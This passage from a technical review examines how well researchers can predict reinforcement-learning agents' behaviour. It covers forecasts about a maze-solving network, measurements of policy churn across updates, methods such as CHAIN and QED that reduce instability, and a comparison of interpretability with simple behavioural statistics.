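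To check that the changes were easy, the team tested about 130 people on 15 games. Scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist, and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may account for part of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain why the scores of agents with far more training collapsed on the same changes. The altered Bank Heist also doesn't look like a simplification, since it adds police cars that constantly chase the player.

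### Forecasts made before opening the maze network

*Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects the posts from the project in which Mini and colleagues studied the cheese-seeking mouse. The series begins with questions for people to answer in advance about how the mouse would behave and what researchers would find in the network.

One forecaster predicted the mouse's behaviour quite accurately, expecting it to head for the top-right corner first and to reach the cheese less often when the cheese was further from the training region. The later regression on distances found the same pattern.

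The answers about the network's internals were less accurate:

| Prediction | Probability given | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something that steers decisions has an obviously readable form | 50% | Channel 55 seems to fit |
| Editing at most 0.01% of activations can easily send the mouse to a range of places | 10% | One edited activation in 32,768 (0.003%) often worked |
| The policy combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part | 70% | The two steering vectors partly support this |

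The Brier score measures probability forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If all three predictions count as true, the forecaster's average is 0.38, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. However, the second and third outcomes are debatable, and three answers are too few to measure the forecaster's skill. The forecaster's guesses about the mechanism are perhaps more informative. They included filters that pushed the mouse out of the bottom-left corner and others that detected walls, but nothing that tracked the cheese. The forecaster predicted the main behaviour quite well despite having a poor picture of how the network produced it.

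### How much one more update changes

A forecast about further training has to account for how quickly an agent's preferred actions change. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this on 15 Atari games by comparing each network with a copy one update older. For agents that take the action with the highest estimated value, policy churn is the share of states in which that action changes. It averaged about 9% per update for DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and 6% for R2D2.

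Researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change an agent's preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the right answer was about one. At 10% per update, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times over 10 million updates.

Assuming that an agent's preferred action stays the same is correct for about 90% of states after one update. Compounding that rate to get 35% after ten updates would be wrong, because actions can switch back and some states probably switch much more often than others. The score is much easier to predict, because many different policies can earn the same return, for example when an action has no effect. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states with each update after the score had stopped improving.

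A small change in the value estimates is enough to cause a switch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximation for how an update on state $s$ and action $a$ changes the estimate for another state and action, $\bar s$ and $\bar a$:

$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \eta\,\big[\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\big]\,\delta(s,a)$$

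Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the error in the estimate being trained. The term in brackets measures how far the two estimates depend on the same weights. Suppose this term is 0.8, the learning rate is 0.1 and the error is 0.5. The other estimate then rises by 0.04. If that estimate is for "left" and was 0.03 below the estimate for "right" in the same state, the agent now prefers "left", although it has learned nothing new about that state.

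Schaul and colleagues tested several possible causes of churn, the switching of an agent's preferred action after an update. Churn stayed high when they fixed the training data, and when they replaced the moving targets with complete returns. Most switches were between actions with different effects. Churn fell when they used a method that widens the gap between the best action's value and the others, and it fell sharply when only a linear function could learn. They conclude that churn comes mainly from noisy updates to a nonlinear network in which every update can affect every state. Changes in the features therefore seem to contribute, but the churn rate alone doesn't show how much the representation has changed, since tiny changes can flip a close choice.

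### Whether to reduce churn

Churn can also be useful, because an agent that keeps changing its preferred actions tries more actions. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time to explore. Schaul and colleagues removed these random actions after the first 2% of training, and the agent still learned well in many games. When they also made the agent act with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. But refreshing that copy about every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit, so DQN seems to produce far more churn than the agent needs to explore.

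Tang and Berseth argue that excess churn is harmful because changed estimates alter which actions the agent prefers, and these changes then bias later updates. PPO is also affected, because it limits policy changes only on the states in its batch. Their method, CHAIN, penalizes changes to the network's outputs on a second batch of states. They report that it reduces churn and improves learning for several algorithms, including with wider and deeper networks.

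Lower churn within one run doesn't guarantee that a new run will produce the same behaviour. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address this second problem for agents that choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. A higher temperature $\alpha$ makes the choice more random. For two runs that share a temperature in a given state, they prove that

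$$\alpha \ge \frac{\max_a |Q_1(a)-Q_2(a)|}{\kappa} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2) \le 2\kappa$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different the two policies are. If the estimates differ by at most 0.4 and the temperature is 4, then $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the divergence is at most 0.2. In practice an agent can't consult a run that hasn't happened, so their method, QED, uses the disagreement between two critics within the same run. It keeps actions more random where the critics disagree and makes them less random as the critics converge. Across 18 continuous-control tasks, they report that differences between runs fell by up to a factor of 100 and the variance of returns by around half, at a modest cost in learning speed. The method makes the next run's policy easier to predict without anyone interpreting either network.

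### Internal evidence against simple statistics

The strongest evidence that an agent's internals help predict its behaviour comes from MuZero, where using the agent's plan more than doubled the accuracy of five-move predictions. But the plan comes from a search that people designed, and the gain was much smaller when the predictor used ordinary activations. In a model-free agent, the stronger results come from editing the network, such as the prediction that removing the buzzsaw pattern would make the CoinRun agent hit buzzsaws. However, predictions about a damaged network are less useful for working out how the intact agent will behave in a new level.

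Simple statistics have done surprisingly well in comparison. Three distances predicted the maze mouse's choice 82.4% of the time, and counting how episodes ended revealed the Crafter agent's habit of walking into lava. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that researchers should analyse behaviour and activations together, because reward curves alone leave out much of an agent's strategy. Some of their clearest findings, such as the foraging agents' return to places with food, came from analysing behaviour.

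Behavioural statistics cover only the situations somebody has tested. A Pong agent's normal scores would not reveal the lazy enemy problem. Examining the network might, for example if editing the activations that encode the opponent's paddle moved the agent's own paddle. The researcher would still have to freeze the opponent to find out how much this matters, but would know to run that test.

A fair comparison would give one predictor a set of behavioural statistics and another the same statistics plus the agent's activations, then test both on the agent's choices in altered games that neither had seen. Chung and colleagues' experiment is close to this design, but it uses familiar kinds of levels, where an accurate simulator already predicts the agent's behaviour better than the agent's activations do.
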